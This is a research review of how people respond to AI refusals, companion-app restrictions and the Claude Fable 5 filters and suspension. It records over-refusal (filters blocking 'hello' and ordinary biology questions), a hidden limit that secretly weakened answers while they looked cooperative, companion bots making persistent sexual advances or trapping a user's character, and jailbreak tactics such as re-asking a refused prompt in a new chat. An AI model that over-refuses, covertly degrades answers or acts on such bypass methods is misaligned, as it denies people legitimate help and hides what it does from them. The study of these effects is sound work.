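Chat logs, which show behaviour rather than opinions, suggest that refusals are a small part of what annoys people. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined two large collections of chats. Refusals made up about 2.5% of replies in one and under 1% in the other, and users' feedback was usually about a poor answer rather than a refusal.

*RAW* (2026) examines whether a refusal makes people stop chatting. It compares how often users wrote again after the model refused their first message with how often they did in similar conversations where it answered. The largest group contained 36,410 GPT-4 Turbo conversations, chosen to include many risky prompts. The model refused in 16% of them, and a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 13.4 percentage points.

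A user who ends a conversation may keep using the service and even keep pursuing the same question. In one example from *RAW*, a user submitted the same jailbreak twice, dropped the chat in which the model refused and continued the one in which it answered.

*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) shows why people might do this. It traces story requests in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and links each user's prompts across separate chats. When the model refused a sensitive prompt, 17% of the prompts that followed repeated the same text within two hours, compared with 8% after other replies. For the average user, about 36% of these repeats got past the refusal. Among people who tried repeating prompts in both the same chat and a new one, repeats worked 7% of the time in the same chat and 28% in a new one. Some of the conversations that *RAW* counts as abandoned may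 therefore have continued in a new chat.

In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, 83% of users' first jailbreak attempts came at the start of a chain of related prompts, before the model had refused anything in it. Most of these users seem to have arrived with a jailbreak ready, which is evidence against the idea that people mostly jailbreak out of immediate annoyance at a refusal. Refusals could still encourage jailbreaking over time, because these users may have learned from refusals on earlier occasions.

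No published experiment seems to have randomly varied how an AI system refuses people and then measured perceived legitimacy, switching to other systems or rule-breaking. A provider could run one fairly easily by showing different refusal messages to different users and recording who repeats the request, tries a jailbreak or cancels. To measure switching, it would also have to ask people where they went afterwards.

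To measure legitimacy, a study of refusals could borrow questions from research on social media. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022) asked American Facebook users whether various ways of moderating posts could be fair and impartial, and whether Facebook should keep using them. Asking similar questions about refusals would help distinguish people who were only annoyed at being refused from people who think the company has no right to refuse at all. None of the experiments and votes above can make that distinction.

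## Case studies of companion chatbots and withdrawn models

When companies have taken away chatbots that people were attached to, some users have said the company had no right to do it. This section covers the companion app Replika, OpenAI's model GPT-4o and the character chat service Character.AI. Compliance here means staying with a system that has safeguards. There is strong evidence of backlash and some evidence that the loss itself hurt people. There is much less evidence about where users went, and nobody seems to have measured whether they came to more harm there.

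### Replika's erotic roleplay

Replika offers an AI companion that users can treat as a friend, partner or spouse. Until February 2023, paying subscribers could also flirt and have sexual conversations with it. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that on 3 February the Italian data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexually inappropriate content. The company had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue. It strengthened its age checks and, without warning, removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere. Companions that used to join in now replied "let's change the subject".

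The researchers collected 12,793 posts from Reddit communities about Replika, covering that January and February. Posts rose from 93 a day to 374. Before the change, positive and negative posts were about equal (24 and 23 a day), but afterwards there were 60 positive and 141 negative posts a day. The share of negative posts didn't rise in the same weeks of 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor a general dislike of updates is a likely explanation.

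Posts containing phrases that suggest mental health problems, such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 (0.13% of posts) to 63 (0.65%). Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. The phrase count is only a rough measure of distress. When the researchers read 100 posts related to serious mental health effects, only 34 explicitly mentioned a struggle, although 32 blamed the change to Replika.

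These users reacted so strongly partly because they felt close to the product. In a survey of 101 people from Replika communities, the average respondent felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though not as close as to a family member. People who join such communities are probably more attached than most customers.

Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321, which is some evidence that people wanted to leave. But someone can ask for a refund and stay, and other users looked for ways around the filter instead. The study doesn't track whether users moved to another app.

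The Italian order concerned Italians' data, but the company changed the app everywhere, so a subscriber in Ohio lost a feature she had paid for because a foreign regulator was worried about children. Users reportedly didn't know why the change had happened or how long it would last. Sexual fantasy is also a very private subject, so Trinkner and colleagues' work on bounded authority would predict resentment even if the company had explained the change well.

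On 24 March the company let anyone who had signed up before 1 February restore their old companion, including the erotic roleplay. In terms of reactance, this was a clever compromise, because people who joined later had never had the feature and so had less to resent. But any minors who had signed up before the cutoff could also get it back, unless the new age checks caught them.

### GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, with GPT-5 and removed the older model for most users. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option. Because the removal was a product change and not a safety measure, the protest is evidence of how people react to losing a model rather than to safety rules.

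Safety became a factor in the GPT-4o case in September 2025. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) gives the dates. On 2 September, OpenAI announced that it would route some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. On 27 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the switch could happen in the middle of a chat. Users who had campaigned to get GPT-4o back could therefore lose it just when they were upset. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February.

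Lai studied the first protest using 1,482 English posts that 381 accounts made on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some people had named their companion and thought it couldn't exist on another model, including one who wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

Lai also asked what turned private grief into a claim about rights. Among posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% also used language about rights, consent or a say in decisions, compared with 14.9% of other posts (risk ratio 1.85, 95% interval 1.28 to 2.68). For posts that described the loss of choice explicitly, the ratio was 2.05 (1.42 to 2.97). Language about friendship, grief and betrayal was hardly more common in those posts (1.12, 0.64 to 1.96).

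This suggests that people questioned OpenAI's authority because of how it had imposed the change, and not simply because they loved the model. However, the two measures overlap in meaning, since a person who complains that OpenAI took away their choice is already close to claiming a right to choose. The link was also concentrated in only 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 of which used the language of rights.

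Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages, running to March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini sorted the posts by theme, reason and demand. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or the relationship, 29% cited users' rights or the illegitimacy of the decision, and 28% said there was no equivalent replacement. (A post could have two reasons.)

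In 5,746 posts, users demanded that OpenAI stop or undo its interference with the model's behaviour, a category that includes the routing and other safety mechanisms. Only 15% of these posts appealed to rights or legitimacy. More of them said that the alternatives weren't good enough (39%) or praised the way GPT-4o talked (30%). Half of the posts that demanded more control for users appealed to rights or legitimacy, as did 44% of those that demanded a fairer transition. People who objected to the routing seem mostly to have felt that it gave them a worse product, and less often that OpenAI had overstepped.

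That conclusion is tentative because the category also covers changes unrelated to safety, and Wu has not yet checked the sorting of demands against human judgement. In an early check of the reasons, one human coder and a panel of five AI models agreed only moderately on which posts appealed to users' rights (a kappa of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

OpenAI also did badly on respect, one of the four elements of fair procedure. At the launch of GPT-5, it had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. In November, a member of its technical staff wrote on X that the model was "insufficiently aligned" and that they hoped it would die soon. About 13% of the posts that made demands objected to stigma, such as portrayals of GPT-4o's users as addicted or delusional.

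### Character.AI and under-18s

Character.AI lets people hold open-ended conversations with AI characters. After a 14-year-old user died by suicide, the company came under intense legal and regulatory pressure. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tightened its rules for minors. It gave teenagers a version with less romantic and mature content. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat by late November, and that until then it would limit them to two hours a day.

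Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of a company restricting a product for its users' safety. Users had about a month's notice, but the loss still distressed some of them badly, according to research that Do and colleagues cite. Trinkner and colleagues' work would predict resentment here as well, because the rule is meant to protect the teenagers themselves rather than other people.

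A bar like this depends on its age check. An adult whom the check mistakes for a child loses a companion until they can prove their age. The check can also mistake teenagers for adults, which lets them keep the companion and escape the limits of the teen version. The most determined teenagers could therefore end up with less protection than before while still using Character.AI, and they would not appear in a count of closed or restricted accounts.

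### Distress across 19 platforms

Do and colleagues looked for a common pattern in 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, including shutdowns, new filters and message limits. For 19 of these events, they had a clear date and enough Reddit activity to measure a change. They used about 7.1 million posts and comments from communities devoted to the platforms, covering the period from 90 days before each event to 14 days after.

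Classifiers and word lists scored each post for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, suicidal thoughts, loneliness and grief. The researchers then fitted an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and asks how far the later data depart from it. In simplified form, the expected level of, say, anxiety on day t is

a + bt + cx(t) + D(t)(θ + ψt)

Here a is the platform's usual level and b is the existing trend. x(t) is the level of anxiety in unrelated communities (those about films, mental health and the Alexa voice assistant), which helps remove the effect of outside events. D(t) is 0 before the disruption and 1 from that day on, so θ is the sudden jump and ψ is the change in the daily trend afterwards. The model is Bayesian and estimates all the events together, so the estimates for events with little data also draw on data from the others.

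| Expression in posts | Average jump | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | odds up 10.1% | 0.3% to 20.6% |
| Stress | odds up 5.8% | 0.2% to 11.9% |
| Suicidal expression | odds up 11.5% | −1.2% to 25.3% |
| Emotional intensity of grief | up 0.23 standard deviations | −0.13 to 0.58 |

Suicidal expression and grief increased, but the intervals for both include zero. Do and colleagues report the increases because their method selects results whose direction is probably right. Average loneliness and depression showed no clear jump.

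These changes are modest for a community as a whole. If 1% of posts normally showed signs of suicidal thoughts, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring that to about 1.11%, or roughly one extra post in every 900. The classifiers also respond to wording, so a user who writes that the company killed her companion might raise the score without being suicidal. But an average over everyone who posts could hide severe distress in a few people.

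The sample probably overstates the effect of a typical update. The researchers included a change only if it cut off access to a companion or if users were recorded reacting badly to it.

Users reacted more strongly when a change removed something the relationship depended on, such as the model itself or romantic conversation. The increase in the odds of suicidal expression was 46% larger than after other disruptions (interval 10% to 91%), and the increase for loneliness was 35% larger (3% to 77%). All five restrictions on what users could discuss were changes of this kind, so a filter that developers consider a small technical change may feel to users like the end of a relationship.

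Half of the 30 disruptions happened for safety or compliance reasons, which include copyright claims and app store rules. The statistical model doesn't compare these with the commercial disruptions, so it can't show whether people accept a loss more easily when it is meant to protect someone. De Freitas and colleagues found that people who imagined their companion had become better at understanding language expected to mourn more than people who imagined no change (21 against 14 on a 100-point scale). Some of the distress after a safety measure may therefore be a reaction to change of any kind.

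### Do notice and transition support help?

Do and colleagues found that companies gave users adequate notice in 10 of the 30 cases. In eight, they offered practical help with the transition, such as a way to export conversations, continued access to an old model or a refund. Five cases were restrictions on what users could discuss, all made for safety or compliance reasons. Companies gave adequate notice in none of these and practical help in only one, whereas they gave adequate notice in five of the 11 shutdowns and withdrawals.

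Practical help from companies seems to limit the rise in loneliness. Where companies offered none, the jump in the odds of loneliness was 49% larger, although the interval is wide (7% to 108%). The gap then narrowed by about 3.8% a day, and at that rate would have closed in about ten days. Companies that help their users may also differ in other ways, and with 19 events it is hard to separate the effect of the help from those differences.

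The researchers found no clear difference in the initial jump based on the quality of notice. Where notice was poor, signs of depression rose about 1.4% a day faster afterwards, but that estimate is uncertain too. These results don't prove that notice is useless, since users who hear in advance may start grieving at the announcement.

That distress would fall in the "before" period and make the later jump look smaller. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Do and colleagues cite, people who were warned before an immersive AI conversation ended felt less loss than people whose conversation ended suddenly.

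Notice doesn't prevent protest, though. OpenAI gave no real warning before the first removal, in August 2025, and about two weeks' warning before the second, in early 2026, yet #keep4o posts in Wu's data peaked around the second. That removal was permanent and the movement was already organised, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of notice. The campaigners had also won the first time, and Laurin and colleagues' work suggests that people fight harder when they think they can win.

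Letting users return to the old version helps more directly. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine that an update had made their companion cold towards them. Expected mourning averaged 51 out of 100, but 39 if the company let people go back. It averaged 8 among people who imagined no change, so the option removed a little over a quarter of the increase. Offering the option when nothing had changed raised expected mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change.

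A company that restricts a product for safety usually can't offer this option to everyone, because it would undo the restriction. It can still let people save their conversations or say goodbye.

### Where users went

*Technically Love* (Chang, Huh–Yoo and Razi, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that people look for less restrictive systems. The study analysed 3,292 Reddit posts from between 2017 and August 2025 by people who described their own romantic or sexual involvement with an AI. About a quarter of the posts concerned the platforms' rules, and many of those were about filters on sexual content. Users often couldn't tell what a filter allowed. For example, one user said he could no longer kiss his AI "waifu" on the neck, although he had been able to have sex with her the month before.

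In these discussions, people commonly asked for or recommended other platforms, mostly ones with looser moderation. Several left a particular app but continued AI romance elsewhere. They complained that they didn't understand the rules and couldn't reach anyone at the company. Their own accounts come close to describing how unfair procedures lead users to leave for less restricted systems. But Chang and colleagues don't count how many people moved, and a person who asks for recommendations may never act on them.

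When the companion app Soulmate shut down, the researcher Jaime Banks collected accounts from 58 users, many of whom tried to recreate their companion on another platform. Soulmate closed for business reasons, but users who lose a companion to a safety rule can also try to recreate it elsewhere.

On 10 April 2026, five Chinese state agencies issued rules, effective 15 July, for AI services that simulate human personality and emotional interaction. The rules forbid providers from inducing emotional dependence and ban virtual partners and relatives for minors. Several large providers responded by restricting or withdrawing user-created characters, while others continued with adjustments. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the reaction in *When AI Companions Disappear*, using 89 discussion threads on the social network RedNote with about 3,400 comments and replies.

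Users copied character descriptions, chat histories and voice recordings to services that still allowed such characters. Some rebuilt their companions by connecting directly to a company's model, and others ran a model on their own computer. Afterwards, one user could carry on talking naturally with a companion that kept details of earlier conversations, but another felt that the companion had become a different person. Not everyone could try, and one person advised to rebuild locally replied that they had no computer.

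People also shared export tools, instructions and technical settings, and sorted through strangers' chat histories for them. The number of people with technical skill is a less reliable predictor of departures as a result, because one person who works out how to run a companion without a provider can show thousands of others.

Differences between providers also affected whom users blamed. ByteDance withdrew the characters from its assistant Doubao but kept those in Maoxiang, another of its products. Some users concluded that the law couldn't have required the withdrawal and that the company wanted to push them towards Maoxiang. Others answered that Maoxiang had different safeguards and a different purpose. When a provider says that a regulator required a change, users can check whether its competitors made the same change, and an honest explanation may still look like an excuse.

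Some Chinese users said they would have accepted identity checks or reasonable charges if they could have kept their companions. This suggests that they objected more to the form of the restriction than to regulation itself. Yuan and colleagues chose their threads for variety, so the findings do not show how common any view or response was. By the time they collected the discussions, 31 of the 120 posts they had selected were no longer public.

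The #keep4o posts contain much less about moving to another model. In Wu's data, only 2.3% of the posts with interpretable content were mainly about alternatives. Lai's explanation is that users saw GPT-4o's personality as inseparable from OpenAI's system, so exit made no sense to them and voice was their only option. A more mundane explanation is that people who had moved to another model stopped posting under a hashtag about keeping the old one. Neither study can distinguish between these explanations. A small group did want a form of exit, and 976 posts asked for options such as preserved versions, open weights or a copy to run locally. A local copy would have no router-based intervention when a conversation turned to suicide.

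### Were the new systems less safe?

None of these studies tests whether the systems people moved to were worse than the original, unrestricted one. Chang and colleagues cite independent tests in which companion systems often objected to an act during intimate roleplay and then went along with it. Those tests give reason to doubt the safeguards on companion apps in general, but they don't compare the apps people left with the ones they joined.

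Adults who left Replika for an app that allows erotic roleplay may have ended up with something no worse than what they had before, because such an app resembles the Replika of January 2023. The same may be true of people who left ChatGPT over GPT-4o. OpenAI had to withdraw an update to that model in April 2025 because it made the model excessively flattering, and later listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. A teenager who leaves Character.AI for an app that doesn't check ages is a greater concern, because Character.AI's teen version already limited romantic and mature content.

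Researchers could settle this by running the same test conversations, such as one with a suicidal 15-year-old, on the original system, the restricted version and the alternatives users say they have switched to. But the original is usually gone by the time anyone wants to test it, so a company would have to test it before imposing the restriction.

The death of a child and reports that minors had access to sexual content prompted these restrictions. The posts that Chang and colleagues studied also describe harm to people who chose to use the apps. A fifth of the posts concerned risky or unwanted behaviour by the AI, including persistent sexual advances and a character that wouldn't let the user's character leave his house. Other users described compulsive use and asked how to stop. However, some experiments have found that companions reduce loneliness, though in another study heavier chatbot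 use was associated with more loneliness and dependence.

Companion apps also expose a gap in the simple formula for when a restriction backfires. That formula counts the harm people suffer on the systems they use, but not the harm of losing one. Let L be the average distress per user that the withdrawal itself causes. The measure now breaks even when the share who leave is

d = (h₀ − h₁ − L) / (hₐ − h₁)

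Suppose again that the measure cuts average harm from 10 to 2 for users who stay, and that the alternative is as harmful as the original, at 10. Without L, the measure couldn't backfire however many users left. If L is 2, it backfires once more than 6/8, or 75%, of users leave. A badly handled withdrawal can therefore increase overall harm even if nobody moves to a more harmful alternative.

L is probably small for most people over a year. By Do and colleagues' estimates, the jump in stress would fade in about two weeks, though the rate is uncertain. But suicide is permanent, and these studies measured only what people wrote, not whether they hurt themselves.

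The size of L also depends on timing. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) examined 150 posts from the first two days after GPT-4o's removal and found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English posts. The sample is small, but Naito reasonably concludes that safety changes become much harder to make once many users are attached to a model. A company that expects to restrict romantic roleplay would do less damage by deciding before launch than by waiting until a regulator forces it to act.

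## Case study of Claude Fable 5: blocked requests, hidden limits and suspension

In June 2026, users of Claude Fable 5 faced three kinds of restriction within four days. Anthropic's filters sent many of their questions to a weaker model, a hidden limit weakened some answers, and then a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw the model altogether. Because all three affected the same product in such a short time, it is easier than usual to compare how people reacted. Compliance here means staying with Fable 5 or another system that has safeguards. There is plenty of evidence of backlash and a little weak evidence that people left. Nobody seems to have measured whether any harm followed.

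### The launch filters

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of organisations that defend important software. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it could offer Fable 5 to everyone because classifiers would redirect certain requests to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Fable 5's outputs).

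Anthropic's earlier biology filters had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The company said it went further because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research, and because its models had become much better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models were better than specialised models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic hadn't trained its models for the task. That skill helps people design gene therapies, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

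Besides catching borderline requests, the wide safety margin is also meant to limit the damage when someone gets past the filter. A small failure could let a dangerous request through if the margin were narrow, but with a wide margin it probably lets through something harmless that the filter was blocking out of caution. Anthropic believed that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 known by the end of June were minor ones of this kind.

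Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports many AI safety measures, defends the decision not to wait in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He points out that Opus 4.8 was still available on the same terms, so people who sometimes got Opus instead of Fable 5 were better off than people who always got Opus. Nobody had lost anything they had the week before, so Brehm's theory of reactance would predict little resentment. Many users were angry anyway, perhaps because they felt entitled to all of Fable 5 once Anthropic had announced it for general use.

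Under a new rule introduced with the release, Anthropic would also keep all business customers' Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to help it detect attacks spread across many requests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on those terms because it would have had to hand over its private questions. So monitoring, rather than refused requests, deterred at least one organisation.

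### How often the filters blocked people

Anthropic said at launch that the filters fired in under 5% of sessions. An earlier Anthropic classifier had a refusal rate of 0.05%, and the company expected the hidden limit to affect 0.03% of traffic. These figures can't be compared directly, because a session may contain one request or several hundred.

If a filter flags a share f of requests at random, the share of sessions with at least one flag is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, where n is the number of requests per session. Working backwards from 5% of sessions gives very different rates per request:

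| Requests per session | Share of requests flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 20 | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.05% |

The figures of 5% of sessions and 0.05% of requests could describe the same filter if sessions averaged about 100 requests and each flagged session had only one flag. Sessions that long are plausible for a programmer running an AI agent but not for someone asking about a rash. A biologist's session may contain dozens of flags, so the share of requests flagged was probably higher than the table suggests. Mowshowitz treats the 5% as a share of queries, which probably overstates how many were flagged.

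The weaker model, Opus, can also answer requests that the filter never flagged. After a fallback, a conversation currently stays on Opus until the user switches back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. If all sessions were equally long, 5% of them fell back to Opus halfway through, and nobody switched back, Opus would answer about 2.5% of all requests.

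Who the filters blocked matters more than their average effect. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the testing firm Vals AI recorded a score of 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score was 55.56%, and Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The filter must therefore have blocked more than a third of the questions. Someone using Claude's own apps, where the fallback is automatic, would hardly have noticed a difference in these answers, but a developer who hadn't set up a fallback would have got no answer to the blocked questions. On Vals AI's overall index, which covers many kinds of work, the two ways of counting gave almost the same result (75.14% and 74.92%).

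Fallbacks may reduce performance more on long tasks. In Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended work by AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it worked on alone and 17.6% of those in which the safeguards triggered a fallback to Opus 4.8. But the fallbacks occurred mostly on science tasks, which may simply have been harder.

A small independent test by seconds0 shows that Fable 5's biology filter did not single out dangerous questions at launch. The classifier blocked 43 of 120 ordinary exam questions, including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. With only 15 questions per subject, the gap between high-school biology and virology could be due to chance.

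Mike Famulare, who models diseases at an institute within the Gates Foundation, reported that Fable 5 switched to Opus at the start of essentially every session on his account. One session contained only the word "hello", according to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. A lawyer wrote in Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* that the model refused bland patent questions because the patents covered drugs. Even Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Goldman.

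Several prominent critics were annoyed by the filters but accepted Anthropic's right to impose them. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote on Interconnects that the filters could be frustrating but that Anthropic was "definitely within its power to do this". He also thought the company was being consistent.

### The hidden limit on AI research

Lambert did not extend this tolerance to the hidden limit on help with AI development. The original system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, lists several methods for weakening answers, including altering the user's prompt and steering the model's internal activity. The user would still get an answer that looked cooperative, but it would be worse.

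Anthropic worried that Fable 5 would speed up rivals whose safeguards might not match its own. Its terms of service already ban using Claude to develop competing models, but the companies that worried it most were also the most likely to ignore the terms.

Anthropic had a serious argument for secrecy. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes its explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it must be robust and takes longer to build. A hidden one can be much narrower and block fewer innocent people. Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so almost everyone else would have had the full model. If the affected organisations sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of it would have been limited (0.03% divided by 0.1%). Large AI developers probably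 send far more than that, which would make the share smaller.

Critics attacked the policy from several directions:

- Lambert told his readers that Anthropic had taken away his access to leading models "in an under the table fashion", which he called anti-science and anti-safety.
- Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the "secret sabotage" would strengthen the argument that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.
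- Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research. AI would keep advancing, he argued, but with power in fewer hands.
- Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, said the limit would hamper people using AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

Neyshabur's complaint seems exaggerated for this limit, which targeted things like training infrastructure and chip design. Howard's is harder to answer, because Anthropic's reasoning holds only if it is a safer developer than the companies it was hampering, and Anthropic was the judge of that. People can also more easily suspect selfish motives behind a rule against competitors than behind a rule against nerve agents.

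Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic may reasonably stop people from using Fable 5 to build competing models, but he objected to the secrecy because of its effect on users the limit doesn't target. If a company admits to secretly altering 0.03% of requests, people may start to worry about 3% of their requests, and half of all organisations may wonder whether they are on the list. He would prefer a visible limit that blocked ten times as many requests, because users who weren't blocked could then stop worrying. Users on social media were already insisting that the real rate must be much higher than 0.03%, and they had no way of checking.

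He also argues that some critics were inconsistent, since every AI company trains its models to avoid certain subjects or do certain things badly, and users can't see most of those limits either. This is a fair point about secrecy in general, but making a model poor at erotic fiction for everybody is different from deliberately giving a particular person worse answers and presenting them as the model's best.

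The day after the release, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff", and apologised. Anthropic updated the system card on 11 June. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and developers would receive a reason for the refusal. Mowshowitz gave the reversal top marks but the explanation a B-minus, because he wanted Anthropic to take more responsibility for how the mistake had happened.

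The spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives as a result. In the September 2026 rules on its help page, Anthropic lists AI development among the categories in which its filters make the fewest such mistakes. The ranking is the company's own and comes without figures, but it suggests that any increase in false positives from the visible version may not have lasted.

Anthropic estimated that the hidden limit would affect far fewer people than the visible filters, but the limit drew angrier criticism from people who tolerated the filters. According to Mowshowitz, Ball also regarded the filters as crude but basically necessary. Secrecy therefore seems to have caused much of the anger, but it can't explain all of it, because the limit also covered a different subject and affected AI researchers, who have large audiences. Willison still opposed the rule after Anthropic made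 it visible, and Howard's objection doesn't depend on secrecy. A few prominent commentators also aren't a representative sample of Fable 5's users, most of whom may never have heard about the limit.

### The suspension

The export-control order of 12 June was a government action, not an Anthropic safeguard. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes it as the first government intervention to suspend general access to an AI model. The order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had got past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

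Anthropic disputed that this was dangerous. In its tests, several weaker models found the same software flaws, and even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its cheapest models, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in concluding this. But if it is right, the suspension withdrew a popular model from everyone and prevented very little harm. A restriction like that can backfire even if few users leave.

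Users' anger seems to have shifted from the government to Anthropic. *Quantitative Analysis*, an article that tracked discussion on Hacker News and Reddit, reports that anger at the government peaked on 12 June and then faded. Distrust of Anthropic grew from 14 June and was stronger than anger at the government by 2 July, just after the model came back. The article doesn't explain how it scored the posts, so these trends are only a rough guide.

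Some of the later anger rested on a misunderstanding. On 9 June, before the order, Anthropic had announced that it would remove Fable 5 from subscriptions on 23 June and charge for credits because it expected to be short of computing capacity. When Fable 5 returned, subscribers could use it for up to half of their weekly limit until 7 July, after which they would have to buy credits. Some called this a bait and switch. Anthropic then extended the subscription period more than once.

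The complaint about stricter filters was better founded. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also flagged more routine coding requests. The government lifted its order only after Anthropic made changes like this, so users were partly blaming the company for something the government had wanted. Replika's users had been in a similar position after the Italian order.

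### Did developers move to Chinese models?

Four days after the order, Gordon (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* predictions that developers and governments would turn to Chinese open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once people have downloaded them. Shares in the Chinese company Z.ai had risen more than 30% in a day after it released its open-weight model GLM-5.2. But share prices and analysts' forecasts aren't evidence of use.

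*Quantitative Analysis* reports figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access models from many companies. It concludes that GLM took Anthropic's customers while Fable 5 was suspended. The last column below is the sum of the paper's figures for DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax, Tencent and Z.ai.

| Week in June | Anthropic | GLM | Five Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 (before Fable 5) | 19.1% | 0% | 66.8% |
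| 9–15 (release and suspension) | 20.7% | 0% | 67.6% |
| 16–22 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 67.2% |
| 23–29 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 65.8% |

The Chinese companies' combined share didn't rise during the suspension. They already had about two-thirds of the traffic in the table before Fable 5's release, and GLM's growth seems to have come largely from other Chinese models. DeepSeek's share fell from 24.5% to 22.1% after the release week, and MiniMax's fell from 15.6% to 11.3%.

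The zeros in the GLM column are wrong. The article's own daily figures show that the older model GLM-5.1 handled about 63 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) a day in early June. Over a week, that is nearly 2% of the first week's total of 24 trillion. The weekly GLM figures match the daily traffic of GLM-5.2 alone, so the article apparently left out GLM-5.1. With GLM-5.1 included, GLM's share still rose greatly, from a little over 1% in the release week to about 7% in the last week of June.

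Whether Anthropic's traffic declined also depends on the starting point. It fell from 5.95 trillion tokens in the release week to 5.63 trillion in the last week of June, at the end of the suspension. But that was still roughly a fifth more than before the Fable 5 launch, when Anthropic's 19.1% share of 24 trillion tokens came to about 4.6 trillion. Anthropic's share fell because the rest of the marketplace grew faster.

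The timing suggests that developers were mainly responding to the release of GLM-5.2, not to the suspension of Fable 5. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on Friday 12 June, and GLM-5.2 became available to developers on Tuesday 16 June. In between, GLM's daily traffic fell from its usual 63 billion tokens to 42 billion on Saturday, 36 billion on Sunday and 50 billion on Monday. It then rose to 262 billion on Tuesday and 600 billion on Wednesday. These figures don't rule out an effect of the suspension, because two of the three quiet days were a weekend and GLM-5.1 may have been too weak to replace Fable 5.

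They also had a good reason to try GLM-5.2 whether or not they could get Fable 5. It cost about a fifth as much as Opus 4.8, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). On Vercel's similar service for routing requests to different models, open-weight models rose from 11% of tokens in April to 29% in June, and much of that growth must have come before the order.

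July is a rough control, because Fable 5 was back by then. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, another open-weight model for long tasks. Moonshot's traffic on Vercel's service more than quadrupled that month, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), and open-weight models reached 36% of tokens. So use of a new Chinese model could grow just as strongly without a suspension.

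Spending followed much the same pattern. Anthropic received about 61% of the money spent through Vercel's service in April, 65% in May, 61% in June and 65% in July. The drop in June could mean that customers left briefly and then returned, but Anthropic's share that month was no lower than in April.

Only one figure bears on individual customers, and it is harder to interpret. When Fable 5 came back, its daily volume on Vercel's service was almost exactly what it had been before, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had never used it before. Vercel concludes that the work returned but came from different customers. However, the model had been available for only four days in June, so most teams hadn't had time to try it. If 100 teams used it then, all of them came back, and another 900 tried it over the following month, nine in ten of July's teams would be new even though nobody had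 left. Some early users may have cut back, since the newcomers should otherwise have increased the volume. The published figures don't show how many of the original teams returned.

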